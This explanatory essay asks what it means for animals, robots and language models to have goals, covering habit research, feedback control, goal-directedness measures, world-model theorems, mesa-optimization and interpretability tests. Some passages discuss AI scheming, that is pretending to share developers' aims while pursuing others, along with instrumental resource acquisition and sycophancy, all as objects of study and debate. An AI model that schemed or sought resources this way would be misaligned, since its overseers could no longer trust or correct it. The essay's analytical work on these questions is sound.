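A single action can also have a habitual part and a goal-directed part. Balleine and Dezfouli propose that habits are often chunks, sequences of movements that an animal selects as a unit and then performs without checking each step. A person might decide to go to work for its rewards, then drive the usual route without considering each turn. They would choose a different trip if the office moved, but they might still turn onto a closed road.

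They tested the idea with a two-stage gambling task. Participants chose one of two options, which usually led to one slot machine and occasionally to another, and then picked an arm on whichever machine appeared. After a win, people who repeated their first choice also tended to repeat their choice of arm, even when the first choice had led to the other machine, where the previous win didn't indicate which arm to pick. Participants seem to have launched both choices as a single sequence. Reaction times fit this explanation. After a win, people took less than 379 milliseconds to make the second choice when they completed the sequence, and more than 437 when they departed from it.

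In an experiment by Sean Ostlund and colleagues, rats sometimes pressed a lever and went straight to the food tray, and sometimes only pressed. Devaluing the food reduced pressing overall, but it affected the press-and-approach sequence less than it affected presses alone. If rats with long training mostly use the sequence, an experimenter who counts lever presses will see a habit, even though the rats may still be choosing the whole sequence for its result. Balleine and Dezfouli argue that devaluing the result of the whole sequence can make the sequence less frequent, but devaluing something that happens partway through will not.

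Habits may also differ from model-free learning. In an exploratory analysis of the app experiment, participants whose choices showed more model-free learning were more likely to be goal-directed after devaluation, the reverse of what the standard account predicts. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed in 2019 that habits don't involve stored values. In their model, an action's habit strength grows each time the animal performs it, whether or not reward follows. If the strength starts at 0 and each press moves it a tenth of the remaining way to 1, it reaches about 0.65 after ten presses, even if none earned food. Reward strengthens the habit only by giving the animal a reason to keep pressing.

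The rule that adjusted the left-turning robot's weight partly resembles both accounts. As in Miller's model of habits, the robot stores no value for turning left, but its tendency to turn left grows only when reward follows. Engineers call this rule model-free because it does not require predicting what actions lead to. The term describes only the training, so a network trained this way could still plan.

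## Can a system pursue an end flexibly without representing it?

Unlike a habit, the patchwork robot's behavior can get it to the charger by a route it never practiced. Many early psychologists thought such behavior showed a mind with an end in view. If they were right, flexible pursuit would always involve a represented goal, and a patchwork robot would be impossible to build.

### A fixed end and varying means

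In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the psychologist William James compared Romeo with iron filings. Filings fly toward a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they press against the card and never go around it. Romeo heads for Juliet just as directly, but if there is a wall between them, he climbs it. James also compared air bubbles with a frog under water. Bubbles that rise into an inverted jar stay there, while a frog that needs air explores, swims back down and comes up outside the rim.

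James thought intelligent agents behave this way because they represent their goal, and "the idea of the yet unrealized end" helps to determine what they do. Some of the experiments he describes make this doubtful. The physiologist Friedrich Goltz removed frogs' cerebral hemispheres, and the frogs often still escaped from under the jar. When other researchers put acid on a headless frog's right knee, it wiped the acid off with its right foot. After they amputated that foot, the frog often used the left one. Two of James's contemporaries concluded that the frog was acting for a purpose. But its spinal cord might simply contain two reflexes, with the second taking over when the acid keeps stinging, much as in the patchwork robot.

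In the 1920s and 1930s, Edward Tolman defined purpose in a way that let experimenters observe it. He called a rat's behavior purposive if the rat kept trying until it reached the food and learned to take quicker routes, and he thought this required no claim about the rat's conscious experience. He later credited rats with map-like knowledge of their mazes, so he did not think they merely responded to cues.

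### Steering by error

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, attributed purpose to machines as well. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. Rosenblueth and his colleagues called behavior purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at a final condition. By this definition, a torpedo that homes in on its target behaves purposefully, but a clock does not, because its orderly running isn't directed at any final condition. The torpedo uses negative feedback, meaning that the difference between its present state and the goal controls what it does next.

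Suppose a torpedo is pointed 40 degrees away from the sound of a ship and turns through half the remaining angle every second. The error falls to 20 degrees, then 10, then 5. If a current knocks it 30 degrees off course, it corrects that error in the same way, although nobody planned for the current. If it corrected too strongly, it would miss: turning through two and a half times the error would put it 60 degrees off on the other side, then 90 degrees off on the original side. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared such widening swings to those of patients with a damaged cerebellum, who spill a glass of water as they bring it to their mouths.

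The torpedo may contain little more than two microphones connected to a rudder, and nothing in it needs to represent a sunken ship. Some feedback devices do store a target, such as the temperature someone has set on a thermostat. The thermostat turns on the furnace when the room is colder than that, but it does not predict what the furnace will do or compare it with other ways of warming the room. The setting represents an end, but the thermostat does not use it to choose actions by their expected results.

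Even the light robot uses some feedback, since it turns back toward the green light if someone bumps it. Habits and flexible pursuit therefore differ in degree. The light robot copes with any disturbance that leaves the light in view, and the patchwork robot copes with many more.

### New routes and new kinds of means

The frog under the jar has a harder problem than the torpedo, because it must first swim away from the air. A device that only reduced its distance from the surface would get stuck against the glass like the bubbles. But it could get free if it had an extra rule to move around at random for a while whenever upward movement stopped, then try going up again. A frog with this rule would eventually escape even if nothing in its nervous system represented the surface.

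Choosing a new *kind* of means is harder to explain. Suppose someone locks the room that contains the charger. The robot could message a worker and ask them to open the door, or take a charged battery from another robot. Neither action brings it closer to the charger, so its distance from the charger can't guide it toward either one. To choose the message on the first attempt, it needs information connecting messages to workers, workers to locks, and an open door to a full battery. A model that predicts the outcomes of actions would provide this.

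A robot without such a model might still succeed. If mistakes have minor consequences, it can try things until something works. Or it may have learned on its delivery rounds to message a worker at any locked door, so it will do the same here and look ingenious. This second possibility is a serious problem when judging language models, which have been trained on many descriptions of people dealing with locked doors. Using a new kind of means is therefore better evidence of prediction than taking a new route, but only if we know a good deal about what the system was trained on.

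### Scoring behavior against a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way of talking about goals, the intentional stance, that does not depend on the mechanism. We predict what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, and we are justified in doing so when it is useful for prediction. We could predict the patchwork robot's behavior by listing its hundreds of responses, but "it wants to get to the charger" is much shorter and usually predicts correctly.

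MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number. By their definition, a system is goal-directed toward a utility function to the extent that we can predict its decisions well by supposing that it is optimizing that function. For a single choice among $n$ options, their measure comes to:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right], \qquad \pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d,\, s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d',\, s]}}$$

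Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $d$ is its decision in situation $s$, and $U$ is the utility function we are testing. $\pi_\beta$ is the behavior we would expect from an agent that pursues $U$ with competence $\beta$. When $\beta$ is 0 the agent chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses the best option more reliably. The measure is how well the best-fitting $\beta$ predicts the system's actual decisions, minus how well random guessing predicts them.

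In their example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right. It can smell which side the cheese is on and moves toward it 80% of the time. Let $U$ be +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction comes from modeling an agent that also goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, which requires $e^{2\beta} = 4$, so $\beta$ is about 0.69. The average log probability of the mouse's moves under this prediction is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2$, or −0.50. For random guessing it is $\ln 0.5$, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moved at random would score 0.

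A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behavior is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this result can add a minus sign for systems that do worse than random. The score stays the same if we double all the utilities, and it is 0 if the system's decisions can't affect the utility.

Doing well at an easy task earns a lower score than doing well at a hard one. One experiment measured scores for optimal behavior in a small grid with a cliff and a goal region. The score for reaching the goal region fell as the region grew, because more ways of behaving would have reached it.

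They also prove that if a system's decisions can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate condition, the system will look at least as goal-directed toward the condition as toward the outcome. For example, an agent working toward next week's result must also look goal-directed toward tomorrow's state. A high score for acquiring resources would therefore not distinguish a drive to acquire them for their own sake from an instrumental subgoal.

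The score can also change with the setting. The light robot would score well for reaching its charger in the training warehouse, but very poorly in a building where shelves hid the light. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that testing a system under deliberate changes might separate true goals from spurious ones. They add that examining a system's internals could have advantages over studying its behavior, if researchers learn to do it well enough.

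### Trying as opposed to succeeding

A low score on this measure could mean that a system isn't pursuing the goal or that it is bad at pursuing it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it like this:

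$$GD = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of its abilities} - \text{random performance}}$$

In one task, a language model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure a block any number of times, but every measurement contains some random error. To measure the model's ability, the researchers separately ask it only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. If this builder averages 18 cm, random choice averages 15 cm, and the model's real towers average 16.5 cm, the model scores 0.5, because it achieved half of the improvement over random choice that its abilities allowed.

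Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on this task and three others in March and April 2025. Most scored below 1 on at least some tasks, often because they took too few measurements. Every model took fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was only a step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor tower anyway.

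The scores compared each model's performance with what its abilities predicted, so greater ability did not guarantee a higher score. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task. They did no better than the other models when they also had to work out which arrangement to build, so their scores were lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes on that larger task but scored very high because they did about as well as predicted. The ranking of the models was similar across tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but its performance still fell well short of its ability.

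All eight models are now well out of date, and the tests excluded reasoning models because they kept inventing the environment's replies, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The method also measures pursuit of a goal written in the prompt, and some of the shortfall could come from competing tendencies, such as a trained preference for finishing quickly. It assumes that a model tries harder on a small subtask than on a long task. Persistence alone can be misleading, as it is with overtrained rats. Everitt and colleagues also counted how many measurements each model chose to take, but some of the weaker models got stuck repeating the same output, and the count could not distinguish this repetition from deliberate care.

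### The mouse with no cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They first imagine MacDermott's mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse wandering at random behaves exactly like one searching for it. MacDermott's measure gives both mice a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in that grid, so the measure only shows that all behaviors there are equally goal-directed.

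This objection is weaker than it looks, because MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the evidence that behavior provides about a goal, and behavior in an empty grid provides none. A mouse that scores 0 there might still want cheese, and we could test this by putting cheese in the grid.

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about the coarseness of goals is more serious. A mouse that goes to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might or might not still go if it could not eat the cheese until tomorrow. Some tests can separate such possibilities, as outcome devaluation separates wanting food pellets from wanting food in general. But any description of a goal can be made more detailed, and no finite set of tests will rule out every alternative. Similarly, an AI agent that reserves spare memory might be pursuing memory, computing resources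 in general, or a finished job, and we would expect different behavior from it in each case.

Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that with two mice that react to each other, the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable, because each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. Looking inside the system may not help either, since different systems can pursue the same goal by different mechanisms. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This shows that raw weights are hard to read, but it is weak evidence that networks contain no goals, because the classifiers did not examine what the networks computed while performing the tasks.

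Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, which found brain activity in mice that tracks how far the animal has progressed through a task, and take this to show that a mouse can reach a goal by representing its progress rather than the goal. That may be right, although a signal that the task is nearly finished carries some information about the goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a system fits the model someone chose for it, and is not an objective property of the system. Much of this is compatible with what MacDermott and colleagues say. They insist on specifying which outcomes the score is about, because any policy that always makes the same choice in the same situation counts as perfectly goal-directed toward its own actions. Two researchers who specify the same outcomes, options and setting should get the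 same score. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if their assumptions are stated openly. However, their objections do rule out a single score for how goal-directed a system is in general, and any direct inference from a high score to a goal inside the system.

### Does flexibility require a model of the world?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behavior does not need internal representations, because an agent can keep checking the world instead. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that a sufficiently general agent must have a world model, meaning an approximation of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term more loosely, for video generators and learned simulators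 as well as predictive models.

Their theorem has conditions on both the environment and the agent. The environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can fully observe, and it is possible to get from any state to any other. Its probabilities don't change over time, and there are at least two actions. The agent receives a goal as an input and always responds in the same way to the same history and goal. Goals can be sequences of up to $n$ subgoals, such as "reach the loading dock, then the bench", or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Then anyone who can query the agent can work out the environment's probabilities with an error of at most:

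$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

$P$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat{P}$ is its estimate. If $P$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for an agent that can handle 51 subgoals, and about 0.05 for one that can handle 201.

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes, and a robot must turn left or right and then push it ten times. The robot succeeds if it turned left and the door opens at most $k$ times, or if it turned right and the door opens more than $k$ times. When $k$ is 6, turning left has a 35% chance of success, so a competent robot turns right. When $k$ is 7, turning left has a 62% chance, so the robot turns left. We can infer from this switch that the door opens about 70% of the time, even though we observed only which way the robot turned first.

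The theorem does not cover agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy can be optimal without revealing anything about the environment's probabilities. The theorem also does not cover the patchwork robot, which pursues one end and can't be given others. So flexible pursuit of a single end does not require a world model, but under the theorem's conditions, competence at many long tasks does.

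Later work relaxes some of the conditions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to partly observable environments, where an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, address the requirement that an agent be competent at every goal. They prove that an agent of a common type will fall below a given standard on some long enough goal unless it behaves optimally. But if the agent does well on goals that depend on a particular transition, its policy must still contain accurate information about that transition. A warehouse robot might therefore have a reliable model of the aisles and a wrong one of the offices upstairs. In their own experiments, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly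 accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals.

The theorem does not show that a world model amounts to a represented goal, because the goal comes from outside. Richens and colleagues derive the model from an agent's behavior and the goals it was given. An agent that follows many different orders must register which order it has received, but this does not mean that it has any end of its own once the order is complete.

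The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses the model. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. An enormous table could list the best action for every history and every goal. We could extract the door's probability from this table with either-or questions, but the table would never predict anything. No real network could store such a table for goals that take many steps, so a network that meets the conditions probably computes something more like a prediction. This is a reasonable guess, but the proof doesn't establish it.

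A robot could therefore have an accurate model of the warehouse and use it for every order, but still go to its charger only because of the green light. If the bulb failed, it would let its battery run down, even though it would have gone straight to the charger if told to.

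## What would count as a goal represented inside a trained network?

The target robot has a state that represents a full battery and guides its choices. A robot that charges only when it sees a green light lacks that state, even if it has an accurate model of its warehouse. Checking a neural network for such a state is hard, even though engineers can inspect every number in it, because training doesn't label the numbers and researchers disagree about what a goal inside a network would look like.

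### Fitting an objective and using one

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. By this definition, a bottle cap isn't an optimizer even though it holds water in very well, because its designer, not the cap, searched for a shape that would do this.

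"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes two objectives. A system's behavioral objective is the one it appears to optimize. Formally, it is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior, would recover. A system's internal objective, or mesa-objective, is the one it uses in its own search. Only an optimizer has a mesa-objective, but every system arguably has a behavioral objective, since we can always say that a bottle cap's objective is to do exactly what a bottle cap does.

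"Keep the battery charged" fits the behavior of all three charging robots in the training warehouse, but only the target robot uses it to choose movements. The engineers scored only deliveries, so they rewarded none of the robots for keeping their batteries charged. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selects organisms roughly for spreading their genes. Plants carry out responses that evolution selected, while humans also make plans, which may include not having children.

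Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. Ngo and colleagues count a policy as having a goal if it chooses its behavior by the outcomes it predicts. Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent with three learned parts. One estimates the current state, another predicts what state each action will lead to, and the third predicts the reward in each state. PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and adds up the predicted rewards. If the reward part has learned to recognize some outcome reliably, that outcome is a goal by their definition.

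One part of such a system can also be wrong while another is accurate. If PlaNet's reward model is biased, improving its predictions of what actions lead to could make it pursue the wrong outcome more competently. Most networks aren't divided into parts like this, so we need criteria for recognizing a goal in an undivided network.

### Four criteria

Suppose engineers suspect that some pattern of activity in a charging robot stands for a full battery. The pattern must first carry information about that goal, so that someone who could see the pattern could tell what the robot was after. This is a weak requirement. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how different fields use the word "representation". In the loosest sense, any state that reliably correlates with something represents it, so a person's heart rate would represent their excitement.

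The requirement is also harder to check for goals. Researchers usually find out what a state represents by comparing it with the world, but a robot that wants a full battery has that goal even when its battery is nearly empty. The state has to correlate with what the robot is seeking. If the robot always seeks the same thing, there may be no variation to measure, so researchers would need to compare robots with different goals, such as one that charges fully and one that stops at 80%.

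The second criterion is that the network uses the information. If the engineers erase it, the robot should get worse at charging. Many states meet both criteria without being goals. A detector that signals "charger here" carries information about the charger, and without it the robot might drive straight past. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the approximate location of a goal square could be recovered from the activity of a language model moving through a grid. The model could see the whole grid, so it might have registered the goal's location the same way it registered the walls.

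Third, changing the state should change what the robot pursues while leaving its skills intact. Suppose the target robot stores its desired battery level as a number, $g$, and chooses the action whose predicted battery level is closest to it:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \left|\,g - \hat{b}(a)\,\right|$$

Here $\hat{b}(a)$ is the battery level the robot predicts if it takes action $a$. It predicts 100% if it uses the charger, 80% if it swaps in a spare battery from the shelf, and 10% if it keeps working. With $g$ at 100, the gaps between $g$ and these predictions are 0, 20 and 90, so it goes to the charger. If the engineers change $g$ to 80, the gaps become 20, 0 and 70, and it goes to the shelf. Its predictions haven't changed, and it drives as well as before.

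A perceptual feature can also seem to pass this test. If the engineers activate "charger here" while the robot is facing the packing bench, it may try to dock with the bench. This redirects the robot without damaging its driving, but changes only where it takes the charger to be. A target robot would then detect that its battery wasn't filling and look elsewhere, whereas changing $g$ would give it no such error to correct. So steering a system by editing an internal state is not enough to show that the state is a goal.

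The setting on a thermostat meets the first three criteria. We can read it, the thermostat uses it, and turning the dial changes the temperature the thermostat maintains without impairing the furnace. It fails the fourth criterion, which requires the system to compare the represented state with outcomes it predicts, because a thermostat compares its setting only with the present temperature.

A goal that is compared with predictions can combine with new knowledge. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives the example of a runner who wants to avoid injury, learns that stretching helps, and starts to stretch. It also describes a rat that knows one route for collecting a large cheese and a small blue one, and another for collecting the large cheese and a small pink one. If the rat averages the two routes, it may walk straight to the large cheese and miss both small ones.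 To collect all three, it has to combine the goals first and then find a route.

Not everyone requires a comparison with predictions. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) follow the philosopher Michael Bratman and look for a state that a system commits to before acting, can realize in different ways, and sustains while it acts. When they copied such a state from a run where a language model was writing in one programming language into a run where it was writing in another, the model usually wrote the same operation in the second language. This is good evidence for the third criterion.

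They propose that the model sustains the goal by repeatedly rereading its instructions, comparing them with the code it has written so far, and doing what remains. This comparison of goal with progress is closer to what a thermostat does. They also report that models of the size they studied do not robustly keep to a goal when something gets in the way, so a system may represent a goal and still be poor at pursuing it flexibly.

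Another proposed criterion is that a representation must be capable of being wrong. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes this along with information and use, while *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues against including it. For goals, the criterion is useful mainly for contrasting them with representations of fact. A robot has made an error if "charger here" is active in front of a blank wall, but if "battery full" is active as a goal when the battery is at 15%, the goal is simply unmet.

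### Why decoding proves little

Researchers usually look for information in a network by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's internal activity as input. Suppose a probe predicts with 95% accuracy whether a robot is about to recharge. It might be detecting the stored target, but it could also be detecting the low battery reading, the charger in view or a turn that the robot has already selected. The same probe might work just as well on the light robot.

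A probe can also find information that the network never uses. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes probes as "fundamentally unable to measure causal properties". In experiments on a network that judged how sentences relate, swapping internal states between inputs showed that the information affected the output at only a few locations. Probes distinguished much less sharply between locations.

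A powerful enough probe may itself do most of the processing needed to identify a goal. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose signals contain enough information to identify an object but need much more processing before the identity is easy to read. Researchers therefore often prefer linear probes, which only add up weighted activity. This makes a positive result more meaningful, but a negative one could mean that the network stores the information in another format.

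Editing the activity gives stronger evidence. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a network trained on the board game Othello. When researchers altered activity that indicated a black piece on a particular square so that it indicated a white one, the network made moves suited to the altered board. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out, this makes it unlikely that the probe had merely found information that the network ignores. But the edited state is like a belief about the board, so it does not show that the network has a goal of winning.

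### Goals stored in the weights

A network can also have a goal without storing a target anywhere in its activity. Suppose another robot multiplies the battery level it predicts for each action by a weight, $w$, and takes the action with the highest score. With $w$ at 1, the charger scores 100, the spare battery 80 and more work 10, so the robot goes to the charger. If the engineers change $w$ to −1, the scores become −100, −80 and −10, and the robot works until its battery is flat. No state in this robot represents a full battery as a target, but the weight determines which outcomes the robot favors.

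Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires the system to represent its objective explicitly, but they do not say whether a weight like this would qualify. Ngo and colleagues clearly include implicit cases, in which a network represents outcomes, predictions and plans somewhere in its weights and activity. The word "explicit" is also somewhat confusing, because neuroscientists often use it for information that a simple probe can read. The number $g$ is explicit in that sense, but so is a battery gauge, which does not represent a goal.

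If we allow implicit goals, someone could argue that the patchwork robot also has one, spread across its hundreds of responses. The third and fourth criteria help distinguish the two robots. Changing $w$ redirects every choice of the robot that uses it, because each choice depends on the same comparison of predicted battery levels. The patchwork robot makes no such comparison, so engineers would have to rewrite its responses one at a time, and any they missed would still lead it to the charger. Real networks could fall in between, with a few dozen places to change instead of one or several hundred.

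Engineers may also need to interpret what they find. Abel and Ho explain that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, because two utility functions can assign different numbers to every outcome and still represent the same preferences. Similarly, a robot that aims for a battery level of 100% and one that aims for zero missing charge would have the same goal but different internal states.

### Chalmers's thought log

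Knowing which concepts are active in a network would still leave its goals uncertain. Chalmers points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even identifying a complete proposition is not enough, because a robot in which "the battery is full" is active might believe that the battery is full, want it to be full, or be supposing it in order to work out what would follow. Philosophers call these different attitudes toward a proposition *propositional attitudes*.

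Chalmers proposes that researchers try to read attitudes such as goals and judgments from a network's internals, and eventually build a "thought log" that lists them over time. In his example, a chess program's log records the goal of winning, then a judgment, with 0.8 confidence, that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. The philosopher David Lewis posed a similar problem in 1974, which was to work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means from all the physical facts about him. Lewis's starting point is hypothetical, since nobody has all the physical facts about a person, but engineers can have nearly all the computational facts about a network.

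To interpret those facts, Chalmers draws on two principles from theories of mental content. One assigns content to a state based on what the state carries information about, and the other based on how the system uses it. Under the second principle, roughly, a system desires something when it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. By this standard, the robot that tried to dock with the packing bench still desired a full battery, because docking would have charged it if the bench had been the charger.

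The methods that Chalmers surveys work better for beliefs than for goals. Training a probe requires examples with known answers, and researchers can check an Othello board to see whether a square is black. They can't check a network's goal in the same way, so it isn't obvious how to extend probing to goals. Another method breaks a network's activity into millions of simpler features. In one of Anthropic's Claude models, researchers found a feature that was active when the model was being sycophantic, but Chalmers notes that a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. Similarly, a feature that is active whenever an agent reserves extra memory might mark a habit of reserving it rather than an aim to have more memory. Models sometimes state goals in their written reasoning, but that reasoning is often an inaccurate account of what produced the answer.

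Chalmers thinks a thermostat plausibly aims at a temperature of 70 degrees, in a generalized sense that doesn't require a mind. This broad sense of "goal" is reasonable for some purposes, but engineers reading a log that used it could not tell whether a robot will just correct its course toward the charger or will also think of asking someone to unlock the door.

### Is there a fact about the true goal?

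Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, doubt that there is a true goal to find. They are replying to the argument that advanced AI will probably scheme, or pretend to share its developers' aims while pursuing others, because many more goals would lead a system to scheme than to be honest. Their main objection is that the number of possibilities doesn't determine how likely training is to produce each one. Belrose later described the section on goals as "an argument in the alternative", aimed at readers who do not accept that objection.

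Belrose and Pope defend *goal reductionism*, the view that talk of goals is just a way of categorizing patterns of behavior. On this view, a network learns many responses to particular contexts, and people may or may not choose to summarize them as a goal. Belrose and Pope argue against *goal realism*, the view that a goal is a separate component that explains a system's behavior. If goal realism were right, we could put a different goal in the same "slot" and the rest of the system would pursue it.

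A trained network is unlikely to have a fully interchangeable goal slot. The system would have to keep information that is useless for its current goal in case another goal needed it, and training the whole network for its task usually works better. But the robot with the weight $w$ has a goal without such a slot.

Another argument concerns a system with an explicit internal objective. Suppose a hospital's planning software gets $N$ possible plans from a language model, estimates the odds that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest odds. If $N$ is 1, the lawsuit estimate makes no difference. If $N$ is enormous, Belrose and Pope expect the software to find strange plans that exploit flaws in the estimate, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate, but they don't expect it to hack its own server or blackmail the administrators.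 So "minimize lawsuits" may describe the software's behavior poorly, even though that is its explicit objective.

This example supports Hubinger and colleagues' doubt about whether search is sufficient. But the software scores plans by how much they resemble past plans that led to lawsuits, and it has no separate model of what would happen if the staff stopped operating. It therefore meets the fourth criterion only weakly, and the argument is weaker against a system that predicts consequences well.

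Belrose and Pope also deny that goals have precise contents. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought there had to be a definite answer to whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots, which are quite often flies where frogs live. Belrose and Pope disagree because they think what a frog represents is always somewhat fuzzy. Rajcic and Søgaard make a related point about a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. The mouse may be directed toward cheese without being aware of its whole goal, since its environment partly determines what the goal is.

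Sometimes the ambiguity matters. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might have learned to go to doors or to red things. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the two tendencies would lead it to different places. Goal realists and reductionists can both accept the result, and neither needs the agent's goal to be precise in every respect.

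One critic defends goal realism with the example of an AI that plays chess. A pawn that reaches the far side of the board becomes another piece, almost always a queen, and nobody has ever seen this AI choose a knight. We could describe the AI by listing the moves it makes in each position, or we could say that it is trying to win. The list gives us no reason to expect a knight, but if the AI is trying to win, we should expect it to choose one in the rare position where a knight is better. The critic accepts that an impossibly large table of human games could also contain that move, but argues that networks tend to learn simple general patterns.

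This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a goal is only a summary of past behavior. However, Belrose and Pope allow that a goal may compactly explain what a system does, and Dennett's intentional stance already justifies talk of goals on that basis. The chess move also doesn't prove the AI represents winning. An AI with a learned rule to play any checkmating move would promote to a knight whenever that gave checkmate, even if the rule were one of thousands of separate responses. We would have better evidence if the AI found winning moves in many kinds of unfamiliar position that no short list of rules could cover.

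Belrose and Pope add that an agent's goal can't change unless its behavior changes in some possible situation, since otherwise the change would have no practical consequences. But suppose an enormous table lists the exact movement the target robot would make in every situation. A system that followed the table would behave identically to the robot, yet the two would respond differently to correction. If engineers changed the robot's stored 100 to 80, they would change where it stopped charging throughout the building. The table has no such number, so they would have to correct its entries separately.

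## Which tests would tell the three kinds apart?

Engineers who don't know which charging robot they have can change the warehouse and watch what the robot does, or they can change the robot itself. A few changes to the warehouse should identify the light robot. Telling the patchwork robot from the target robot is harder, because the patchwork robot also copes with many changes.

### Five changes

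The engineers first stop the training algorithm so that the tests can't reinforce anything. They then change something and let the robot learn about it only where it happened, for example by setting the robot down at a charger that has no power. Finally, they return the robot to a distant aisle with a low battery and record its first attempt.

In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) simulated this procedure in small mazes. An algorithm that stored one value for each location, much like the model-free rat, could not head for a newly placed reward or avoid a new barrier until it traveled the route again. An algorithm with a full model of the maze could do both immediately. Some parameter settings made a capable algorithm fail, but none made an incapable one pass, so passing such a test is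 stronger evidence than failing it.

The three robots should behave as follows once each has had a chance to find out about the change:

| What the engineers do | Light robot (habit) | Patchwork robot (flexible pursuit) | Target robot (represented goal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the power to the charger under the green light and install a working charger, with no light, elsewhere | Keeps going to the green light | Goes to the old charger, and may come across the new one when other responses take over | Goes straight to the new charger |
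| Block the usual route with pallets, leaving the light visible above them | Stops against the pallets | Drives up to the pallets, backs out and usually arrives by another aisle | Takes another aisle from the start |
| Install a kiosk that swaps an empty battery for a full one | Ignores the kiosk | Ignores the kiosk, unless an existing response happens to suit it | Uses the kiosk when it is closer |
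| Power the motors through the floor, so that an empty battery no longer stops deliveries | Keeps charging | Keeps charging | Keeps charging, because a full battery is its target |
| Look for a stored target and lower it from 100% to 80% | Has no target to edit | Has no single number to edit | Stops charging at 80% throughout the building |

The floor-power test changes what a full battery is worth to the warehouse but not to the target robot, so it is not quite outcome devaluation. The target robot has no reason to stop charging, whereas a robot that charged only because it predicted more deliveries would stop. The test can therefore separate a system that seeks a full battery for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means, but continued charging does not show that the behavior is a habit.

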